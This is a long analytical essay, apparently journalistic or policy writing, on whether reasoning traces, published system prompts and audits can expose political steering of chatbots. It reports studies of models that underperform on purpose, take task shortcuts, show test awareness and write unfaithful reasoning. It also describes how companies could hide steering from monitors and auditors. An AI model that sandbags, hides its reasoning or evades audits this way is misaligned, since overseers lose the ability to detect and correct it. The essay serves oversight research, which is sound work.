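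The argument is serious, and the evidence on penalties has become stronger since OpenAI first made it. It also justifies reasoning summaries better than the wish for a clean screen does, because a summary can meet the demand for presentable text while the original stays unchanged.

The damage to reasoning comes from grading it, and a company can display reasoning without grading it. Secrecy usefully removes a temptation to grade, but a firm commitment not to grade would deal with the problem more directly. Secrecy doesn't prevent accidents either. In the errors at Google and Anthropic, the reasoning reached the company's own scoring system, which would have happened whatever users could see. Secrecy also didn't prevent the decline in Astra. Ordinary users don't see that model's full reasoning, and OpenAI believes it did not grade the reasoning directly.

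It is also hard to tell how much secrecy helps keep reasoning candid. A fair test would compare two versions of the same model, one from a company that displayed the full reasoning and responded to complaints about it, and one from a company that kept it hidden. No such comparison appears to have been published. Outsiders also cannot check whether hidden reasoning is candid, because they cannot read it.

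The main objection to hiding traces is that outsiders can't check them. Candid reasoning helps the public only if someone who would object to its contents can read it, and a company is unlikely to object to a slant it chose. Hiding traces to keep them candid therefore leaves any evidence of political steering with the company suspected of it.

Even testers whom OpenAI invited had limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. The UK institute reports that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks, and warns that this could undermine monitoring that depends on summaries.

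Publishing test results makes up for part of this loss. The Frontier Model Forum calls the monitoring of reasoning a "fragile capability" and recommends that developers publish their evaluations of it. OpenAI did so for Astra, even though the results were unflattering. Without that report, the public would probably not know that the model's reasoning had become less informative. But the company decides what to test, and none of the monitoring tests it discusses by name concerns political slant.

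### From cheating on tasks to political values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns misconduct on tasks. Baker's and Google's models took shortcuts, and Astra attacked a decoy or underperformed on purpose. The controllability tests instead measure whether a model can follow instructions about its wording while it answers exam questions. Nobody in these studies trained a model to favour a party or a research institute and then watched what happened to its reasoning.

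The lesson about penalties probably applies well to politics. A grader that marks down certain sentences makes them rarer, whether they reveal cheating or a preference for landlords. The effect could even be stronger in political cases, because a slanted answer about rent caps leaves less definite evidence than a programming shortcut does. Google could count the hacks that its model did not mention because the evidence was in the program.

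The findings about awareness of a monitor apply less well to ordinary questions about housing. OpenAI's test used an openly forbidden act and a prompt that described the monitor, and these questions involve neither. No one has shown that models write less about politics when they have reason to expect readers. An auditor's questions might still look different from a tenant's, and hundreds of nearly identical questions about rent caps could well look like a test. In 54,218 programming tasks that OpenAI replayed from its own staff's work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

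The closest evidence on opinions comes from one of OpenAI's monitorability tests, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion". Judging by its name, the test adds a patient's view to a medical question. The addition shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to make an independent case for them. Unlike in most of the other tests, this problem persisted even when the reasoning was long. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. By contrast, Young found that older open models mentioned hints far more in their reasoning than in their answers. A reader who looks only at the trace may therefore now miss an admission in the answer.

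A patient's medical opinion is still very different from a political preference chosen by a company. Cleaner reasoning also doesn't change the search log, since only a change to the display can hide a page the model requested.

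## Who reads traces, and can they catch steering?

Even if a trace names the Property Market Institute, nothing follows unless someone opens the panel, recognises the name and tells other people.

### How many people look

No provider appears to have published the share of users who open traces. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's Boris Cherny (bcherny), who said most people don't look at Claude Code's thinking, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said something similar about the Gemini app. Neither gave a number, and both were defending a decision to show less, but they are probably right. Claude Code's users are largely programmers, who have more reason than most people to check what a model is doing.

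In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave figures on ChatGPT use that Willison quoted on his blog. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Everyone else had no reasoning to look at that day, so these figures are an upper limit on the share who could have read it. The limit is presumably higher now, but the figures don't measure how many people open the reasoning panel when they have one.

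The few people who do read traces can be very attentive. One programmer who replied to Cherny described stopping Claude whenever its thinking went in the wrong direction. Another runs small programs that scan the thinking text and interrupt the model when it calls a fix "pragmatic", which in that programmer's experience means the fix is bad. Both were looking for mistakes in their own projects, not a political slant, but a similar program could scan for the name of a chatbot's owner.

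### Does reading a trace improve judgement?

Researchers have mostly used exam questions, web tasks and fictional job applicants to test how traces affect readers. Their experiments suggest that traces increase people's trust more reliably than they help people spot problems.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight science and maths problems, each with an AI's answer. The problems were too hard for most of them, and half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. People who also read the full reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 accepted 75.0% of the right ones and 54.0% of the wrong ones.

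In those figures, traces helped people recognise right answers but made almost no difference to how they judged wrong ones, which is where someone looking for steering needs help. The figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. A group that saw arguments for and against each answer did better, accepting 46.9% of the wrong answers. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

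Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they rated a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

A reporter may know something that the model doesn't, such as who funds the Institute. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a similar situation with 752 people who played hiring managers. In the second half of the experiment, participants could see a personality rating for each candidate and knew that the AI could not. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning.

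The personality rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Showing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which may explain part of that gap. An effect of a few points wouldn't stop a determined reporter, but it suggests that a fluent argument can make people rely less on what they know.

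The experiment closest to political opinion is by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?* They showed each of 800 people one moral scenario, with a model's reasoning and verdict, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had damaged some of the reasoning on purpose:

| What the researchers did to the reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error |
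|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| Removed a step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented a detail | 66.3% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |

A trace that leaves out a company's influence belongs in the second row. Real omissions are probably even harder to notice, because nobody prompts ordinary users to look for errors.

A confident tone also made readers less likely to report an error. According to the team's statistical model, a reader with a 50% chance of reporting an error in neutrally worded reasoning would have about a 38% chance if the wording were confident.

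People who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this to mean that agreement discourages scrutiny, but participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error may have made them disagree with the verdict. If the researchers are right, users who share a chatbot's slant are the least likely to report it, and people with different politics need to read the traces.

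### Pleasant traces and useful ones

The traces people like aren't necessarily good for checking. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning to 50 people. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led them to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often. Similarly, the 80 people who read explanations of maths problems in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found the clearer version more useful and easier to use, but it did not make their judgements more accurate.

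A company could therefore make its trace score better in every customer survey while making it less useful for accountability. Wording alone can change how people see a chatbot. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, built a chatbot that displayed a short statement of its aims for five seconds before giving advice. People described the chatbot as trustworthy and competent when the statement stressed expertise, and as warm and caring when it stressed emotional support. The software wrote the advice from the same prompt in both cases.

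Users don't necessarily pay attention to an answer's sources either. *Trust Me on This* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing an answer's sources increased trust more than anything else did on factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. Many political questions are subjective, so readers may overlook the sources where a slanted selection matters most.

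Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check an AI assistant that carries out tasks on the web. One participant read in the trace that the assistant had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying the assistant had followed a "reasonable" process.

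The team then designed a new display, which helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident than before. Each of the team's three studies had only 12 participants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people doing programming tasks were also often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

These participants had to decide whether an answer was good. A reporter looking for steering sometimes has an easier job. People could see that a chatbot had searched for its owner's posts without having to judge an argument about Gaza.

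### Picking out the sentence that mattered

It is much harder to tell which part of a trace affected the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took reasoning that two open models had written about school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and checked whether a later sentence changed. Then they showed 80 graduates four of the earlier sentences and asked which one had affected the later sentence.

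Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and people who took longer did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

This test is somewhat unfair to human readers. In one example, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which a reader could reasonably skip. Also, changing the next few words doesn't necessarily change the final answer.

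Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the final answer. At each step of a model's reasoning, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then:

importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this had no effect. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of a particular point, and the chance of reaching its eventual answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important on the page. In the smallest model the team studied, only about 2% of steps changed this chance by more than ten percentage points.

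The readers in this study were language models, not people. Without special training, the best of them scored only a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, mainly with reasoning that led to wrong answers. The solutions came from small models working on maths, so the figures may not apply to a current chatbot discussing rent.

In a side experiment on questions closer to opinion, Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 moral disputes, with and without a cue that favoured one side. The model agreed with that side 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. But with the cue, only 15% of its responses contained any step that noticeably changed the likely answer, compared with 58% without it. The cue had often determined the answer before the reasoning began. A sentence in a trace about a company's instruction can therefore be good evidence that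 the instruction exists, even if writing that sentence had no effect on the answer.

### Why a few readers may be enough

Most users can miss the steering without making it safe for the company, because one good report can start an investigation. Suppose a trace states the steering with probability *p*, and a competent reader sees and reports a given trace with probability *r*. If the chatbot gives *n* answers on the subject, then:

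chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

Here *pr* is the chance that a given answer leads to a report, so (1 − *pr*)ⁿ is the chance that none of the *n* answers does.

Suppose one user in 100 opens the panel, one in 100 of those recognises what it shows, and one in ten of those tells anyone. These illustrative numbers make *r* 1 in 100,000. For *p*, one could use 0.25, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Over a million answers, the chance of at least one report is then about 92%. If the trace states the steering only once in 1,000 answers, the chance falls to about 1%. If the model never writes it down, *p* is zero and readers can't find it this way, however many there are.

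How the company displays traces matters as much as the model. If summaries drop half of the mentions, the chance of catching steering falls from 92% to 71%. If the company instead moves the panel somewhere less obvious and a tenth as many people read it, the chance falls to 22%. With both changes, it falls to 12%.

The formula optimistically assumes that each answer is an independent chance to find the steering. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has told its summarising model never to mention instructions, and that *p* is zero for every answer if it has and 0.5 if it hasn't. The average is still 0.25, but the chance of a report is now about 50%, because in half of the cases the traces contain nothing to find.

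Readers don't spot problems independently. After one person posts about a trace, others go and look, as happened with Grok 4, so a first report can quickly lead to many more. But if nearly everyone who reads traces shares the chatbot's slant, they may all overlook the same sentence.

A large audience also produces false alarms. Suppose an unsteered chatbot writes something suspicious in one trace in 1,000. With the same small share of competent readers and 100 million answers, there is a 63% chance that somebody reports at least one of these traces.

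### What a reporter needs before publishing

The evidence required depends on the claim. For the tenant's chatbot and its preferred institute, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The chatbot opened the Institute's pages | A saved search log from one run |
| It usually does so when asked about rent caps | Many runs, with every run counted |
| It favours the Institute over comparable sources | Control questions and a check of ordinary search results |
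| The Institute's pages changed its advice | Many runs with and without those pages |
| The company arranged this | The instruction itself, an internal document or an admission |

Repeated runs protect against luck. If a chatbot does something odd in 5% of runs, a user who tries 30 times has a 79% chance of seeing it at least once and being able to take a screenshot. That screenshot would be genuine but would give a false impression of how the chatbot normally behaves. A reporter should decide how many runs to do before she starts, and publish both the total and the number that showed the behaviour.

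Control questions help rule out innocent explanations. She could ask about a housing subject on which the Institute has no known position, and about a nonpolitical subject, as The Decoder did with mangoes. She should also enter the chatbot's search queries into an ordinary search engine. If the Institute comes first there too, the company may not have steered the chatbot toward it.

Rewording a question shows how much the result depends on its wording. "Would a rent cap make housing cheaper?" and "Would a rent cap hurt tenants?" suggest different answers. If the chatbot agrees with whatever each question implies, it is probably flattering the user rather than promoting the company's view. Even a tiny change in wording greatly changed what Grok 4 searched for.

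Willison's post about Grok 4 is a good model for saving and presenting the evidence. He published a video of the run and a link to the shared trace, where readers could see the full list of pages and posts the searches returned. He also posted the instructions Grok printed, described his own question as "an obvious gotcha", and included a contrary run and xAI's later explanation. A reporter who has to rely on a screen recording should capture the whole conversation, with the date, the model's name and the settings.

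She should also look for the system prompt, although a published copy with no sign of steering doesn't clear the company. When she asks the company for a reply, she should ask specific questions, which are harder to evade. The company can easily deny that its chatbot is biased, so she could ask instead whether any instruction mentions the Property Market Institute and, if so, when someone added it. She can also ask the company to release the full reasoning behind her saved conversation, which it can read if it has kept it.

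### Misleading screenshots and plausible sentences

People who post screenshots choose which ones to post. They can crop out an earlier message telling the chatbot to act like a lobbyist, or leave out 29 runs in which nothing unusual happened. Some will have a political or commercial reason to embarrass the company.

Faking a trace has also become easier. GPT-6 Astra often follows instructions about its own reasoning text, so a hoaxer could tell a model like it to mention a secret instruction in its reasoning. The trace would be real model output, but its claim about a secret instruction would be false. Before relying on someone else's screenshot, a reporter should reproduce the behaviour from a new account with no saved memories or personal instructions.

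A trace that seems honest can also mislead a reader. Suppose it includes the sentence "My instructions prefer the Institute, so I'll start with its paper." The model may have made up the instruction. Even if the instruction exists, the chatbot might have opposed rent caps without it. The experiments by Levy's and Du's teams give little reason to think that the reader could settle either question by reading more carefully.

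She could test it instead. If the product lets users choose their sources, she could ask the question 50 times with the Institute's website available and 50 times without it. If the chatbot advised against a rent cap in 40 of the first 50 runs and 38 of the second 50, she would have no good evidence that the Institute's papers changed its advice, though it may still favour them. If the second figure were 15, she would have strong evidence that the papers changed its advice.

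Neither result would show who was responsible. Without a document or an admission, she could still report that the chatbot repeatedly opened the Institute's pages first, that its trace mentioned an instruction to do so, and that the company would not say whether the instruction existed.

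## Could published instructions or outside auditors do better?

A reporter who reads about a company's instructions in a chatbot's reasoning trace can't tell from the trace whether those instructions exist. If the company published its system prompt, she could look them up. She could also test the chatbot's answers without reading its reasoning, or ask an outside auditor who can see more than the public.

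### The "white genocide" replies

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one exchange in which Grok answered a question about a baseball player's salary by explaining "white genocide" and an anti-apartheid song.

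Outsiders could see without a trace that something was wrong with Grok, but they had no good way to find the cause. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of a change to its prompt. Yet when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea of "white genocide," Grok denied it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

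xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then confirmed that the prompt was responsible. Its statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not say who had made the change.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and anyone can see what changed and when. According to IT-Online, xAI said the public would be able to review every change and give feedback. It also promised stricter internal checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

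xAI already had a policy of leaving its prompts unprotected. In February, Al-Sibai reports, Babuschkin defended it on the grounds that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". But users still had to get the text out of Grok and then decide whether to believe it. A published copy saves them the first step and comes from the company, not the chatbot.

Publishing the prompt might not have exposed the May instruction, though. xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its code review. If a company copies its prompt to GitHub only after review, an edit that skips review will change the chatbot but not the public copy. To show such an edit, the public copy would have to update automatically from the prompt the chatbot was running. Two months later, xAI partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line that Willison could not find in the published history.

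### What readers have learned from published prompts

Anthropic began publishing prompts earlier and under less pressure. Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first batch, in August 2024, covered three Claude models and came with a promise of updates. According to a repost of an article from *The Verge*, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies that had made their prompts public as of May 2025.

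Anthropic's first batch of published instructions included some about values. One of them, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*, was that Claude "doesn't engage in stereotyping, including the negative stereotyping of majority groups". This instruction is not undisclosed steering, because its exact wording is public and people can openly debate whether a chatbot needs the last part.

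A history of changes to a chatbot's instructions is more useful to a reporter than a single copy. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) turns Anthropic's published prompts into a series of dated edits. If a chatbot's answers about housing changed in March, a reporter could check whether its published instructions changed then too.

Published prompts can also clear a company of suspicion. Drew Breunig, who reviewed a 17,000-word prompt for Claude, found many "hotfixes", lines that patch problems discovered after release. One told Claude to recognise Trump as president, because its training data ended in October 2024. A screenshot of a trace with the words "my instructions say Trump is president" would look alarming, but anyone who had read the full line in the published prompt would see that it was a factual correction.

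### What a published prompt leaves out

By late 2026, Anthropic was publishing only one version of each current model's core prompt, according to *System prompts*, the introductory page to its prompt collection. That version applied to some chats with web search off. Anthropic kept the other versions private, including those it used when search was on. The March 2026 copy of the page didn't include this information, so readers at the time could easily have assumed that the published prompts applied to every chat.

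This omission matters a good deal for political questions. If the tenant asked Claude about rent caps with search turned on, an unpublished version of the prompt would apply, and an instruction about which sources to prefer would be most useful in that version. The published prompts also don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude. A housing charity's advice service would run on the charity's own instructions, which it may never have shown anyone.

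A published prompt also doesn't describe training. Platformer gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of the chatbot that Anthropic released in 2024 as a demonstration. Researchers found the parts of the model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. Claude then recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Anthropic disclosed the change, but a company could secretly amplify a favorable view of landlords in the same way, and its published prompt would still be accurate.

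Something outside the prompt may have influenced Grok's softer answers about Musk in April 2025, since xAI had already removed the February instruction. The Decoder reported that by May the chatbot had also become more cautious about climate change and about Trump's approach to democracy. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the cause was training, the search system or another instruction.

### Checking the published copy

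Outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, but they can partly check. Developers can run many of the same models without the company's consumer prompt. A reporter could therefore paste the published prompt into a developer account, turn off search both there and in the consumer chatbot, ask each the same question a few hundred times, and compare the answers.

Suppose the consumer app advises against a rent cap in 130 of 200 runs, and the developer version does so in 90 of 200. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons, so something in the app other than the published prompt is probably changing the answers. It might be a hidden instruction, but it might also be a filter, a saved memory or one of the versions that Anthropic says it doesn't publish. She would have good reason to ask the company about the gap, but it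 wouldn't establish misconduct.

She could also delete a single line from the published prompt and rerun the test to measure that line's effect, which nobody can learn by reading it. A vague sentence about "balanced sources" might change the advice more than a sentence that caused outrage online.

Both comparisons would miss a bias that came from training, because they use the same model throughout. If training had biased the model against rent caps, both versions would be equally biased against them.

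### Testing the answers

A behavioural audit, such as Arcuschin and colleagues' matched comparisons of job and loan applications, needs neither reasoning text nor the company's cooperation. It examines finished answers, so it can detect the effects of training and filters as well as instructions. Betley and colleagues found Claude's bias towards Anthropic in this way, and most of the traces they read would not have revealed it.

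But the auditor has to decide what to look for, and detecting a small slant takes many answers. Suppose a chatbot used to advise against rent caps half the time, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing a change. If the share has risen to 70%, the auditor needs about 90 answers from before the change and 90 from after. If it has risen only to 55%, the auditor needs about 1,600 from each period. Checking 200 political subjects that closely would take 640,000 answers, and the auditor would need to have saved half of them before anyone suspected a problem.

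A company could defeat such an audit by making the slant depend on the user. If a chatbot favoured the Property Market Institute only when its saved memories suggested that the user was a tenant, an auditor with new accounts would find nothing. The company could also train the model to answer well-known test questions carefully, or introduce the slant after the audit was over.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for the test. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the US government, reserved the right to do this in its draft rules for buying AI. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft would let the government run unannounced tests with its own questions and require it to reveal them only if it cited bias as the reason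 for acting against a contractor.

But secret questions also protect the tester from scrutiny. A government has its own political preferences, and the public can't judge whether a hidden test treats left and right alike. A company that depended on federal contracts might reasonably guess which answers officials wanted and adjust its model to give them, in which case the audit itself would have caused value steering.

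### Letting qualified outsiders read the full reasoning

Some outsiders already see more than the public does. Developers shared their internal models and raw reasoning with METR for a pilot assessment, under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman want this kind of access to become normal, but only for "qualified third parties", such as evaluators working inside the companies, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. Their list doesn't include journalists, though a political scientist might qualify as an accredited researcher if whoever grants the accreditation thinks political slant is worth studying.

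Their proposal covers more than access. They collected 21 measurements that companies could disclose about how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. They scored each from 1 to 5 on five counts: how informative it is, whether a tested method exists, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily a company could collect it, and how likely companies would be to agree. They then picked an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on:

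1. Access: outsiders can read the raw reasoning and learn enough about the model's design to tell whether it needs that reasoning for complex tasks.
2. Naturalness: a person can follow the text, as rated on a scale from 0 to 4.
3. Faithfulness: the text reflects the computation, as measured by several tests, because no single test catches every kind of failure.
4. Detection: the company reports what share of harmful behaviour its monitoring system misses.
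5. Uplift: the company reports how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

The scores were partly a matter of judgement, since Davies and Bearman defined only the top and bottom of each scale. Naturalness tied with a measure of how much the model writes, and they chose naturalness because it measures readability directly.

Davies and Bearman then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None had reported the full set of indicators, and all three got full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. Davies and Bearman argue that reporting the full set is feasible, since at least one company has reported each indicator. That reads their results generously, because a partial mark can mean that a company tested only one kind of task, or gave outsiders summaries instead of raw reasoning. Uplift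 is the only area where the audit shows that a company has already done everything they ask.

They also want someone to repeat the audit with deeper access, because the current disclosures are based largely on the companies' own tests. They concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee improvement. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors and released it anyway.

### Would such an auditor look for political steering?

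Monitoring would probably not do better unless someone changed what it looks for. Davies and Bearman are concerned with dangerous conduct, such as AI agents hacking other systems, and they describe the risk as models taking "unsanctioned actions". A slant that a company chose is sanctioned, so it falls outside that description. A monitoring system could earn an excellent detection score by catching every attempted hack, yet fail to flag thousands of answers that favoured one research institute.

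The framework could cover politics with little change, because it specifies what companies should report and leaves the choice of tests open. To test faithfulness, an auditor could use the hint test with the owner's opinion as the hint. To test detection, the shared set of scenarios could include a chatbot instructed to prefer a friendly think tank.

A company could still use the terms of access to limit what an auditor finds. It could choose the auditor, supply the model without the consumer app's prompt and search rules, or forbid publication of anything it considered confidential. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw reasoning if this is proportionate to "a specific assurance objective", which leaves the company to decide which objectives count.

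Even an auditor who can read everything may find no mention of a chatbot's political slant in its reasoning. But she is better able than the public to compare the running system prompt with the published one, read the instructions given to the summarising model and inspect the lists of blocked websites. These checks don't depend on the reasoning being complete or accurate, so they may be more useful than the reasoning for detecting political steering.

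### What US law requires

The July 2025 executive order on partisan judgments in federally purchased models doesn't require companies to tell the public anything. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memo implementing the order divides disclosure to agencies into two levels.

At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. Many companies publish such documents anyway, and the documents don't have to include the system prompt. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political questions. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

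The Energy Department turned the Office of Management and Budget guidance into a contract clause in May 2026. On request, a contractor must describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour, and summarise its tests for ideological bias. The clause also requires default answers that don't favour any party or viewpoint. This is stricter than the order, which permits a slant that users can readily see. But the clause doesn't yet apply to the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

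GSA came closest to requiring a trace. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft it circulated in March, would have required systems that reason, search or act in several steps to summarise their intermediate steps and give complete sources, with direct links and relevant excerpts. Government users would have found all this in the output, in an audit trail or, where applicable, on the screen. That is more than ChatGPT's Sources panel offers the public, but a summary could still leave out the sentence that mattered.

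The June draft kept a version of this duty, according to Pullin and colleagues. It also barred contractors from introducing partisan judgments through training data selection, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the reference material a model retrieves, system prompts and other configuration (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The draft let contractors withhold trade secrets, and a company might well argue that its system prompt is one.

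GSA dropped much of this before the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments has been removed. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The article does not mention the duty to summarise reasoning, so it is unclear whether that duty survived.

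*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that formal rulemaking will follow, so the text may change again. The clause governs what the government buys. The chatbot version federal employees use can have its own prompt and filters, so a clean test result would reveal little about the app on the tenant's phone.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to products sold to the public, but its transparency duties mostly cover things other than a chatbot's instructions. Companies must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Users can't learn from either disclosure whom a chatbot has been instructed to favor.

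The Act also requires these providers to keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request. This documentation covers the training process, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A deliberate political slant could fall under those headings, but the authorities must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential material. The Act contains no general duty to publish a system prompt or display a model's reasoning.

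| Rule | What the company discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memo, minimum level | Use policy, summary document, user guidance, feedback channel | The purchasing agency |
| US budget office memo, enhanced level | System prompts, filters and bias test results, if the agency asks | The purchasing agency |
| Energy Department clause | Description of system prompts, summary of bias tests, on request | The department |
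| GSA's March draft, since replaced | Summary of intermediate steps, links to sources | Government users and auditors |
| GSA's final clause | Notice of changes that materially increase bias | The government |
| EU AI Act, public duties | Notice that the user is dealing with AI, summary of training content | Users and the public |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Training process, design choices, aims of the model | Authorities, on request |

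A reporter in the United States could file a freedom of information request for what agencies receive, but the law exempts confidential business information. GSA's March draft would have gone further by barring the government from releasing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it.

### Which methods cover each other's gaps

| Method | Steering it can reveal | Who can check | How a company could defeat it |
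|---|---|---|---|
| Public trace | Instructions the model writes about, and searches it runs | Any user who opens the panel | Summarise or hide the trace, or train the model to write less |
| Published prompt | Written instructions in the published version | Anyone | Run a different version, or steer through training |
| Behavioural audit | Any consistent effect on answers, whatever its source | Anyone with a suspicion and enough runs | Slant answers only for certain users, or prepare for known tests |
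| Qualified access | Private instructions, source rules and full reasoning | Approved outsiders | Choose the auditor, narrow the assignment, restrict publication |

Reasoning traces and behavioural audits work well together. One odd line in a search log can give auditors something to test, and a few hundred matched questions can then show whether it reflects a pattern. Nobody would have thought to test whether a chatbot searches for Elon Musk's views on Gaza until someone saw one do so. If a company hides its chatbot's search queries, auditors have to guess what to test.

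A published prompt with a dated history also helps auditors narrow down why a chatbot's answers changed. If answers about rent caps shift on the day a new line appears, that line is the likely cause. If they shift and the published text hasn't changed, the company has altered something else, or the published text isn't the one in use. This check would have been useful for the April 2025 change in Grok's answers, but xAI didn't start publishing its prompts until May.

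Only someone with inside access can then find out which of those it was. An auditor with that access wouldn't necessarily need to publish any private text. If an audit had shown that a chatbot consistently favours the Property Market Institute, the auditor could answer a few narrow questions, such as whether any prompt, search rule or filter names the Institute, and when someone added it. Such answers would reveal very little to a competitor. But the auditor's assignment would have to cover political steering, and the company could not be allowed to veto the answers.

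A slant that came from training is the hardest kind to trace to a decision, whatever combination of methods is used. An audit can measure the slant, but the prompt, the search log and the reasoning may show no sign of it. The evidence of intent would be in documents such as the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers. Davies and Bearman mostly avoided asking for information about training because companies regard it as highly sensitive and are much less likely to disclose it. That makes sense for finding out whether a model is dangerous, but an auditor would have to read the raters' instructions to establish whether a company meant its chatbot to oppose rent caps.
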